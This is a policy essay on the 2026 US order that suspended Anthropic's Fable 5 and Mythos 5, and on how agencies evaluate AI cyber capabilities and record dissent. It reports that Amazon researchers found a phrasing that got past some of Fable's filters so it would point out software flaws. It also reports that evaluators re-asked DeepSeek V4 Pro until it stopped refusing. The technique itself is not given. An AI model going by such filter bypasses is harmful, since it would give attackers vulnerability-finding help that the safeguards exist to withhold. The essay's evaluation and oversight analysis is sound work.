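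Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's models. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get the previous Mythos model. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened Anthropic with such controls.

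Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week, found a way to phrase requests that got past some of its filters and made it point out flaws in software, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and they suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

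Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Fortune (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly.

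The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. This seems to have been intended, since a US official said that when Amodei phoned to point out what the letter would mean in practice, Lutnick answered that this was the goal (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)).

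### How the models came back

Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke to Anthropic by phone on Saturday 13 June. The company's engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA thought its changes weren't good enough and asked for more, the US official told Axios. The company then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

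On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the permission to the Commerce Department. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5, especially for partners abroad.

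Oddly, Mythos 5 came back first. Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters, and Mythos 5 had fewer filters to get around, so Amazon's report doesn't explain why the order covered both models. The earlier dispute over who had access explains this better, as does Lutnick's decision to let Mythos 5 return only to organisations he had listed.

### Who took part in the decision

Critics, including Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said no reporting showed that experts at CAISI or the NSA were involved. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, the talks with Anthropic included Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs export controls. None of the seven tests AI models professionally, which gave the critics some reason to worry. Quartz (2026) reported that Trump authorised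 the restriction himself.

Some evidence suggests that the NSA was involved. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site summarising a Politico story, reports that a senior White House official said the agency had verified Amazon's findings. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, relays the same story and says officials felt they had "proof". An unnamed official defending a controversial decision isn't an ideal source, but the Post had separately reported that the NSA wanted controls, so the agency probably had a part in the decision.

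What the NSA verified is less clear. Its staff could have confirmed within hours that Amazon's technique worked. It would have taken more work to find out whether the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, and there is no account of the NSA doing this before the letter went out.

The evidence is weaker for CAISI. Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He did not say that CAISI had looked at this bypass before 12 June. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, so the tests could have taken place that Friday or the following week.

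Nothing published so far shows that anyone asked CAISI's opinion before Lutnick signed the letter, but its absence from the early stories does not prove that officials excluded it. Most of the reporters' sources were political officials and people close to the companies, and a government tester who had promised a developer confidentiality would be unlikely to talk to reporters. The centre may also have had useful results already, since Anthropic says the US government helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

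The table gives the roles that officials, Anthropic or press reports have described. "None reported" means only that.

| Body | Before the letter of 12 June | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department leaders | Lutnick and Kessler joined the talks; Lutnick signed the letter | Led the negotiations |
| CAISI | None reported in the decision | Held technical meetings, tested the safeguards, rejected the first fixes |
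| NSA | Reportedly verified Amazon's findings | Joined the technical talks, rejected the first fixes |
| Treasury | Bessent took Jassy's call and joined the talks | Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, joined the technical talks |
| National Cyber Director | Joined the talks | Joined the technical talks |
| White House science office | None reported | Joined the technical talks |
| CIA | None reported | Officials planned a meeting with Anthropic |
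| CISA and ODNI | None reported | None reported |
| State and Energy departments | None reported | None reported |
| UK AISI | Tested Fable's safeguards before launch | None reported |

CISA is the most surprising gap, because the order took a defensive tool away from companies whose security CISA is responsible for supporting, and because CISA is one of the three lead agencies under Executive Order 14409.

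The form of the order partly explains why so few were consulted. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Lutnick instead sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Kessler said that this letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to. The consultation duties in Executive Order 14409 didn't apply either, because they concern the NSA's benchmark and the voluntary framework.

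Lawyers in other departments might have questioned the legal basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, cites an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that customers use these models remotely, and that the export rules don't control remote use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court appears to have tested the letter's legality.

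After the shutdown, officials consulted far more widely. One source told Axios that Washington had involved many more agencies than a single technical problem would normally need. The US official said that various agency heads gradually approved Anthropic's changes before the models returned, which sounds close to a requirement for concurrence. Lutnick described the work as ensuring "alignment across the US Government", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A handful of people could take the models down in a day, but restoring them required several agencies to agree. That may have been prudent, but it meant that any mistake in the first decision would last for weeks.

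### The government's case

In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source as saying that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this suspicion with it.

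There was a reasonable argument for acting quickly. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable has the same abilities behind its filters. If Amazon could get past some of the filters within days and obtain something minor, a hostile intelligence service with more time might obtain something serious. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* similarly argues that easily bypassed safeguards on such a model could create enough risk to justify government intervention.

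A bypass matters more when the model behind it is more capable, which also partly answers the complaint that officials singled out one company. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

Officials were also angry at how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that this was "not a real issue". Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports the same complaint from a senior official. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour Executive Order 14409 as well. That seems unfair, because the order was a week old when Fable came out, taking part was voluntary, and the framework explaining how to take part was not due until August.

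### Anthropic's case and the experts' letter

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, described the weakness as narrow. The company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so it had tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be narrow or take a lot of resources to find. Thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff had not produced a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks.

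Anthropic tested this further over the next two weeks and reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples were unremarkable. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a method that gave Amazon unimpressive results might have given someone else better ones. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, while its most valuable products were offline and a stock market listing was approaching. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for that judgement too, and CAISI's reported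 refusal to accept the first fixes suggests that it was not entirely satisfied.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Reuters dates the letter to Sunday 14 June and CyberScoop to the next day. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that every AI model needed to be able to answer them.

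The signatories know how defenders work, so officials should have taken seriously their warning about what defenders would lose. But most of the signatories had presumably not seen Amazon's report, and they were unlikely to have secret information about foreign access to Mythos. Their letter is therefore little help in judging the risk of diversion.

The two sides also disagree about whether the government approved the release. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and that the government "did not object". Two days later the company was claiming explicit approval, as was a person close to it who spoke to Reuters. No named official has confirmed that approval. Both sides could be sincere, because no rule defined who could approve a release. Someone at one agency may have told Anthropic to go ahead while the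 NSA's leaders were asking for controls.

Some people doubted that security was the real reason. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about the administration's motives, CyberScoop reported. Sacks denied any connection. A written finding from CAISI before the order would have made his denial easier to believe.

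### Three questions in one argument

The two sides disagreed about what the model could do, how well its safeguards held, and what the government should do about it. Different agencies are best placed to answer each of these questions, but both sides tended to argue as though a single fact would settle the matter.

The model's capabilities were hardly in dispute. Anthropic had been warning about them since April. CAISI could measure them with the filters off, and the NSA could compare the results with hackers' existing tools. Amazon's report adds little evidence about them, because its researchers tested a model with the filters on and got answers that weaker models could also give.

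The real technical dispute was over how well the safeguards held. Testers could settle this by applying the bypass to a large set of forbidden tasks, say 200, ranging from trivial to very serious. Anthropic would be right that the weakness was narrow if the bypass unlocked ten trivial tasks, but the government would be right to worry if it unlocked 150, including the serious ones. CAISI should lead the test, and UK AISI could provide a quick second opinion because it had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

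Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task they unlock, how much skill they require and how easy they are to discover. These seem like the right things to measure, but a developer shouldn't grade jailbreaks of its own model.

What the government should do depends on more than test results. It needs an intelligence estimate, coordinated by ODNI, of whether Chinese or Russian military intelligence would seek out the model and gain much from it. CISA knows which defenders rely on the model, Treasury knows how exposed the banks are, and the State Department would hear from allies who lost access. Commerce has the legal power, so it was reasonable for Lutnick to make the determination, but his department couldn't have supplied most of this information.

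It also depends on which standard the government applies. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools would. Under a capability-based standard, they restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic made an incremental-risk argument. Hoefer thinks the case for the capability-based standard is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

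The administration never published its standard. The comment about the bar that Mythos set suggests that officials cared about the most capable models, regardless of what weaker ones could do. If so, Anthropic's tests on GPT-5.5 didn't address the danger, which lay in what Fable's filters were holding back. Officials would have needed a test of how much the bypass would release, and Amazon's few examples couldn't show that.

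### What wider consultation could have changed

A quick comparison by CAISI would probably have changed the finding a little. Its staff could have tried Amazon's examples on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, perhaps within a day, and officials would have learned from someone other than Anthropic whether weaker models could do the same. But officials would still have known that the bypass worked, and people at the NSA who had wanted controls before the launch would presumably still have wanted them.

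The remedy could have changed much more. Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a better filter, and kept Fable available for everything else. The eventual fix was a stricter version of this arrangement. CISA could have argued for letting trusted American organisations keep Mythos 5, as Lutnick did two weeks later. Anyone who knew the company could have pointed out that many of its engineers are foreign nationals, whom the letter barred from using the model they had to repair. Lutnick exempted them on 26 June as well.

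In fairness, Lutnick may have been able to make those exceptions only because of what officials learned in the meantime. A partial block on 12 June would also have needed Anthropic's cooperation. Officials say Amodei refused to do anything, while the source close to the company says Anthropic did not refuse to resolve the issue. If Anthropic had received a written demand to block cybersecurity questions by midnight, with Amazon's examples attached, its response would have made clear which account was right. Anthropic says it got a deadline by telephone and no details.

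Consultation would have taken time. Fable had been public for about three and a half days when it went offline, so two more days of testing would have lengthened its exposure by more than half. If the government was right, a foreign intelligence service could have used those two days to collect software flaws and the code to exploit them, which it would have kept after the shutdown. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which might have revealed such an attack but could not have undone it.

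To use invented numbers, suppose an official thought there was a 1 percent chance that a two-day delay would lead to an attack costing $10 billion. The expected cost of waiting would be $100 million. If CAISI found that the bypass unlocked only trivial tasks, the official might lower the chance to 0.01 percent, and the expected cost of leaving Fable online for another two days would fall to $1 million. If CAISI found that it unlocked serious tasks, the official might raise the chance to 10 percent and have a much stronger case for shutting the model down. A fast test can therefore be worth having even in an emergency, but because of the expected cost of waiting, nobody should simply leave the model alone while the test runs.

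The shutdown also did harm. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that it hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The harm grew over nearly three weeks, whereas the information that might have narrowed the order would have taken a few days to collect. The government should probably have asked Anthropic on Friday night to block questions about cybersecurity, kept the export letter ready in case it refused, and had CAISI and the NSA test the bypass over the weekend. That would have given the government most of the protection it wanted with much less harm.

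### How officials handled GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a quieter version of the same process. OpenAI at first limited the models to a few partners at the government's request. Their preview began the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected users.

Much less is known about who took part. One source told Axios that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions about the release and couldn't see what was happening in Anthropic's talks. No published account shows whether CAISI or the NSA had tested the models before the government made its request.

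The delay was much less disruptive because no customer had to stop using a product. OpenAI's partners could look for flaws in their own software while officials decided, and the limited preview lasted less than two weeks. Talking before a release is clearly better than ordering a recall, but Anthropic had talked to the government before releasing Fable, and this didn't prevent the restrictions. The difference may be that OpenAI got a definite request and later a definite answer, while Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether Anthropic ever got one.

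Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's order. This makes it hard to treat the GPT-5.6 preview as evidence that voluntary consultation works on its own.

In mid-June the administration official had told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. The government has not explained whether it made the request because somebody had concluded that GPT-5.6 was that capable or because officials had begun to hold back less capable models.

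## Why agencies disagree and how disagreement is recorded

The administration official gave the level of Mythos as the bar for government review, but that level is hard to define. UK AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the later version finished a simulated attack twice as often as the earlier one. Two agencies could have measured that level competently and reached different results because they tested different versions.

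### Three in ten or six in ten

The simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and Kimi K3 later attempted it too. A model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to take control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, which the institute received later, finished in 6 of 10.

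Ten attempts don't pin down a success rate very well. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well, and for small samples statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 successes in 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83 percent.

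Suppose a model counts as covered if it can finish the attack at least half the time. Both intervals include 50 percent, so neither result establishes whether the model is covered. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

| Rule for a 50 percent threshold | Earlier version (3 of 10, 11–60%) | Later version (6 of 10, 31–83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the model if its observed rate is at least 50% | Not covered | Covered |
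| Cover it only if the whole interval is above 50% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cover it unless the whole interval is below 50% | Covered | Covered |

Two agencies could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about both versions, because one requires proof of danger and the other requires proof of safety. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose which rule to use, since more testing can't settle that.

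More testing would narrow the intervals. If the later version finished 60 of 100 attempts, the interval would be about 50 to 69 percent, with its lower end just above the threshold. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. Mythos Preview probably costs several times as much to run, but testing it would still cost far less than wrongly taking a model off the market. Showing that a model with a true rate of 52 percent was above the threshold would take thousands of attempts, and the agencies should probably stop arguing over whether a model that close is above or below it.

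These results don't even establish that the later version was better, because if the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. Better evidence comes from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version never completed and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

The result also depends on what an agency counts. The earlier version finished only 30 percent of its attempts, but it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent). If an agency set its threshold at half the steps, the earlier version would easily meet it. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each has a 30 percent chance, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97 percent of the time.

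### What else evaluators do differently

Elicitation can change a model's result more than a new version does. For example, evaluators limit the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model may read and write. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If an agency had set its threshold at eight hours, the token limit would have determined whether the model reached it.

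An agency may have good reason to set a low token budget. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks because a fixed limit lets it compare new models with old ones, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. On the simulated networks, where it wants to see how far a model can get, it allows 100 million tokens and expects that Mythos Preview would do better still with more. Tests with a low fixed limit are better for tracking how fast the field is moving, while tests with a high limit are much more useful for deciding whether to restrict a model.

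Smaller choices in testing also affect results. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt recommended by the developer, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, but UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

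Safeguards can complicate capability tests even when everyone agrees to bypass them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly those involving reverse engineering, and that testers repeated their requests until it complied. An evaluator who scored the first refusal as a failure would have reported a weaker model. Bypassing a refusal also doesn't always help an attacker. CAISI found that the best public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to malicious cyber questions less detailed, so a test that counted answers and one that measured their usefulness could give different results.

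Agencies can also get different results because they set models different tasks. UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" test simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. An official who read only that the model had failed might wrongly conclude that power stations were safe. No one was defending either of UK AISI's test networks. The NSA's classified benchmark may well include defended networks, in which case the NSA could report a lower success rate for the same model and both agencies would be right.

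Agencies can also disagree because they consulted the same institute a few months apart and received very different forecasts. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

### How many months behind

Estimates of how far open models trail the leading models appear to disagree. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so people often use these estimates to measure China's lag. UK AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, while Epoch AI put it at an average of four months since January. People can quote Epoch AI's figure to make the American lead look small, or the upper end of UK AISI's range to make it look large.

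But UK AISI measured only cyber ability, while Epoch AI's four-month lag is for general ability. Epoch AI has since estimated the cyber lag separately, and its *Open-weight models* lists both estimates. The general figure given below for UK AISI comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which took it from outside data.

| | General ability | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 4 months | 6–7 months |
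| UK AISI | 4–8 months | About 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on simulated networks |

The two headline figures differ by at most three months, with Epoch AI's at 4 months and UK AISI's at 7. When Epoch AI estimated cyber ability specifically, its figure rose by two or three months, to within a month of UK AISI's result for simulated networks. So at least two-thirds of the apparent disagreement seems to come from asking different questions. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI's cyber estimate is for GLM-5.3 in October and UK AISI's is for GLM-5.2 a few months earlier, so some of the change could be real.

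UK AISI's own tests also gave differing results. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test one skill, but only matched a model from almost seven months earlier when it had to carry out a long attack by itself. UK AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has many short tasks but only a few networks for testing long attacks.

"Months behind" also measures only how long ago the leading models scored as well as the follower does now, not how long the follower will take to reach today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag much as CAISI does, by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. On a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, this method put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind because its score of 51 matched that of GPT-5.4, while the best closed model at the time scored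 60.

Epoch AI gives the average gap as four months, or 8 points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so an official could truthfully describe the same gap as four months or as eight months of OpenAI's progress.

Part of the disagreement, however, is about evidence, and rewording the question won't remove it. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability, while yaroslavvb estimated 3.4 months. CAISI's tests included its private benchmark, PortBench. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so CAISI's use of a private benchmark may explain much of the difference.

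### How intelligence agencies write down a disagreement

American intelligence agencies have been arguing over shared documents for decades and have a procedure for it. The most formal document is a national intelligence estimate, which gives the joint view of the agencies on a question such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, normally runs the process:

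1. The Council writes down the questions that the estimate has to answer and agrees them with the agencies.
2. A national intelligence officer, who is the Council's specialist on the subject, produces a draft or supervises one.
3. The agencies comment on the draft, and their representatives meet to go through it line by line.
4. An agency that still disagrees can have its view printed in the text or in a footnote, under its own name.
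5. The heads of the agencies review the estimate, and the Director of National Intelligence approves it.

The 2004 law that created ODNI requires these estimates to include the alternative views of intelligence agencies. A dissenting agency only has to convince the lead author that its view is sincere, even if the lead author thinks it is wrong.

Agencies can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about how well the evidence supports it. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the NSA all judged that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence and the NSA had moderate confidence, and the published assessment gave both levels. The agencies' August 2021 report on the origin of Covid-19 recorded differences in both conclusion and confidence. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an animal, with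 low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three could not decide.

If a model finished 3 of 10 attempts, one agency might conclude with low confidence that it was below a 50 percent threshold, and another might decline to judge. An official who saw both judgments would learn that ten attempts weren't enough.

### The aluminium tubes

In the best-known failure of this system, the dissent was printed where readers could see it. In 2001 and 2002, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had built and run centrifuges, thought they were probably casings for ordinary artillery rockets. The tubes had much thicker walls than a centrifuge rotor needs and were the same size as those Iraq already used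 in its 81-millimetre rockets.

The national intelligence estimate of October 2002, which the agencies produced in under three weeks, adopted the CIA's view. Its key judgements said that Iraq's efforts to obtain the tubes, together with other findings, were compelling evidence that Saddam Hussein was restarting his nuclear weapons programme. A single sentence in brackets recorded that the Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but agreed, for other reasons, that the programme was under way. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and saw no persuasive case that Iraq had restarted a coherent programme.

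The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated after the invasion and published its findings in July 2004. It concluded that the information available at the time pointed to rockets. It also found that the CIA had not involved the Energy Department's specialists, the government's leading centrifuge experts, when it arranged tests of how fast the tubes could spin. That autumn the Iraq Survey Group, which had searched Iraq for weapons, found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges.

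The right experts had seen the evidence, reached the right answer and got it into the estimate, but this didn't help much because their dissent became less prominent at every step on its way to the people who had to decide. The CIA's public version said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but didn't name the Energy Department, which employed the centrifuge experts. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations in February 2003 that "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" disputed the CIA's interpretation, which made the Energy Department seem to be siding with Saddam Hussein. That July, a senior official told reporters he didn't think President Bush had read every word of the roughly 90-page estimate.

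A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the daily briefings were even more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate, and that their repetition made a few sources seem like many. A rule that covers the formal assessment can do little about the one-page summary that the president sees instead.

### The experts who could not see the report

In September 2002, the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons and sent drafts to the Defence Intelligence Staff, whose scientists specialised in chemical and biological weapons. Brian Jones, who ran the section responsible, thought the drafts stated too firmly that Iraq was still producing chemical agents. His superiors told him that a new secret report removed the doubt, but that neither he nor his staff could see it.

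Jones put his reservations in writing on 19 September, and one of his analysts did the same the next day. Their managers considered the objections but did not change the text. The dossier came out on 24 September with no indication of the objections.

Lord Butler's official review of the affair concluded in 2004 that senior managers should have arranged for the experts to see the report instead of judging its importance themselves. By then, the Secret Intelligence Service had withdrawn the report because it no longer trusted the source. Jones's team might not have caught the problem with the source in 2002, but they could have asked whether the report described something that a chemical weapons programme would actually do. In 2003, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee separately recommended that if an analyst formally wrote to a manager with concerns about a joint assessment,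 the manager should pass those concerns to the chairman of the committee that produced the assessment.

Jones received the drafts and could comment on them, so the government had nominally consulted his section. But he couldn't rebut evidence he hadn't seen, and the people who relied on the dossier didn't know he had tried.

If the NSA Director told the officials he consults under Executive Order 14409 only that a classified test had settled the question, they could end up in Jones's position.

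In July 2025 the CIA released a review (CIA, 2025) that criticised how agencies had prepared the assessment of the 2016 election. It cited a rushed timetable, uneven access to the most restricted evidence, the sidelining of the National Intelligence Council, and too much involvement by agency heads. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director who ordered the review, is a Trump appointee with an obvious interest in discrediting the assessment, which a bipartisan Senate committee had judged sound in 2020. Even so, the problems listed in the review would be procedural faults regardless of who raised them.

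### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

Much of the disagreement about what a model can do should shrink with a little money and patience, because the model can attack the same network another ninety times in a week while a skeptical agency watches. The argument about Saddam Hussein's intentions could not be tested this way. People did test Iraq's aluminum tubes, though, and the argument about them dragged on anyway, so patience may be scarcer than money. The comparison with Iraq works better for the judgements that come after the test, such as whether a hostile group would use the model and how much it would gain.

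The agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programs and tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. AI evaluators, by contrast, are more likely to underestimate capabilities, as UK AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest.

If an evaluator answers every failure with "it would have worked with a bigger token budget", no test can prove them wrong. That is uncomfortably close to what went wrong over Iraq. An agency should instead say how many tokens it thinks the model needs. If it thinks a model would finish the attack with 500 million tokens, it should run the test with that many and change its mind if the model still fails.

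Unlike the tubes, a model may also change between the test and the meeting, as Mythos Preview did. A dissent about one version may then be wrong about the next, even if no one made a mistake.

The comparison holds up best on access. Jones lacked a report that his own government had, while an AI evaluator may lack the model itself because the company won't provide it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (September 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If ministers had asked the institute about those models, it would have had to work from public versions and the companies' own accounts. Consulting it would still have been sensible, but its answer would have deserved much less weight than its results on Mythos Preview.

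### The CIA and the National Intelligence Council

The procedure for recording dissent works only if the agencies take part. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, according to two US officials cited in *‘Little lily pads’: US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in autumn 2026. The Council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of subjects such as Iran and Russia. The CIA continued to share intelligence and help with some reports, but its analysts focused on their own assessments.

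In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. ABC News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials* reported that a Council memo released a week earlier had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was working with a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said that the two officials opposed Trump, but gave no examples.

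Gabbard also ordered the Council and the team that produces the president's daily brief to move from CIA headquarters to her offices. Beth Sanner, who had overseen the brief in Trump's first term, called moving it "a huge mistake" in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard moves production of President's Daily Brief from CIA* (2025). She thought the move, which was supposed to strengthen Gabbard's office, would weaken it by separating it from the CIA teams that did most of the work.

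Accounts differ on what caused the break. Sources in Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* blamed a task force that Gabbard had set up in April 2025. The CIA thought the group was ignoring the rules for handling and declassifying secrets, and ODNI officials thought the CIA was blocking the group's access to intelligence. The later report puts more weight on Gabbard's decision to revoke the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. Both could easily have contributed.

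The CIA denies that it withdrew. Its spokesperson, Liz Lyons, said that the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the Council and the daily brief. The two sides may mean different things by participating, since an agency can send intelligence to the Council without co-writing its assessments. The several officials who described the break are anonymous, but their accounts mostly agree.

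The effects are also disputed. Two people familiar with the matter said that the Council, which had also lost staff, was producing assessments more slowly, and five current and former officials said that none of the assessments had focused on the war in Iran. An ODNI official replied that output was close to "historic trendlines". Two former officials and a current one said that some analysts were now careful to avoid writing anything at odds with the White House's views. If that is true, it is a bigger problem for recording dissent than any disagreement between agencies.

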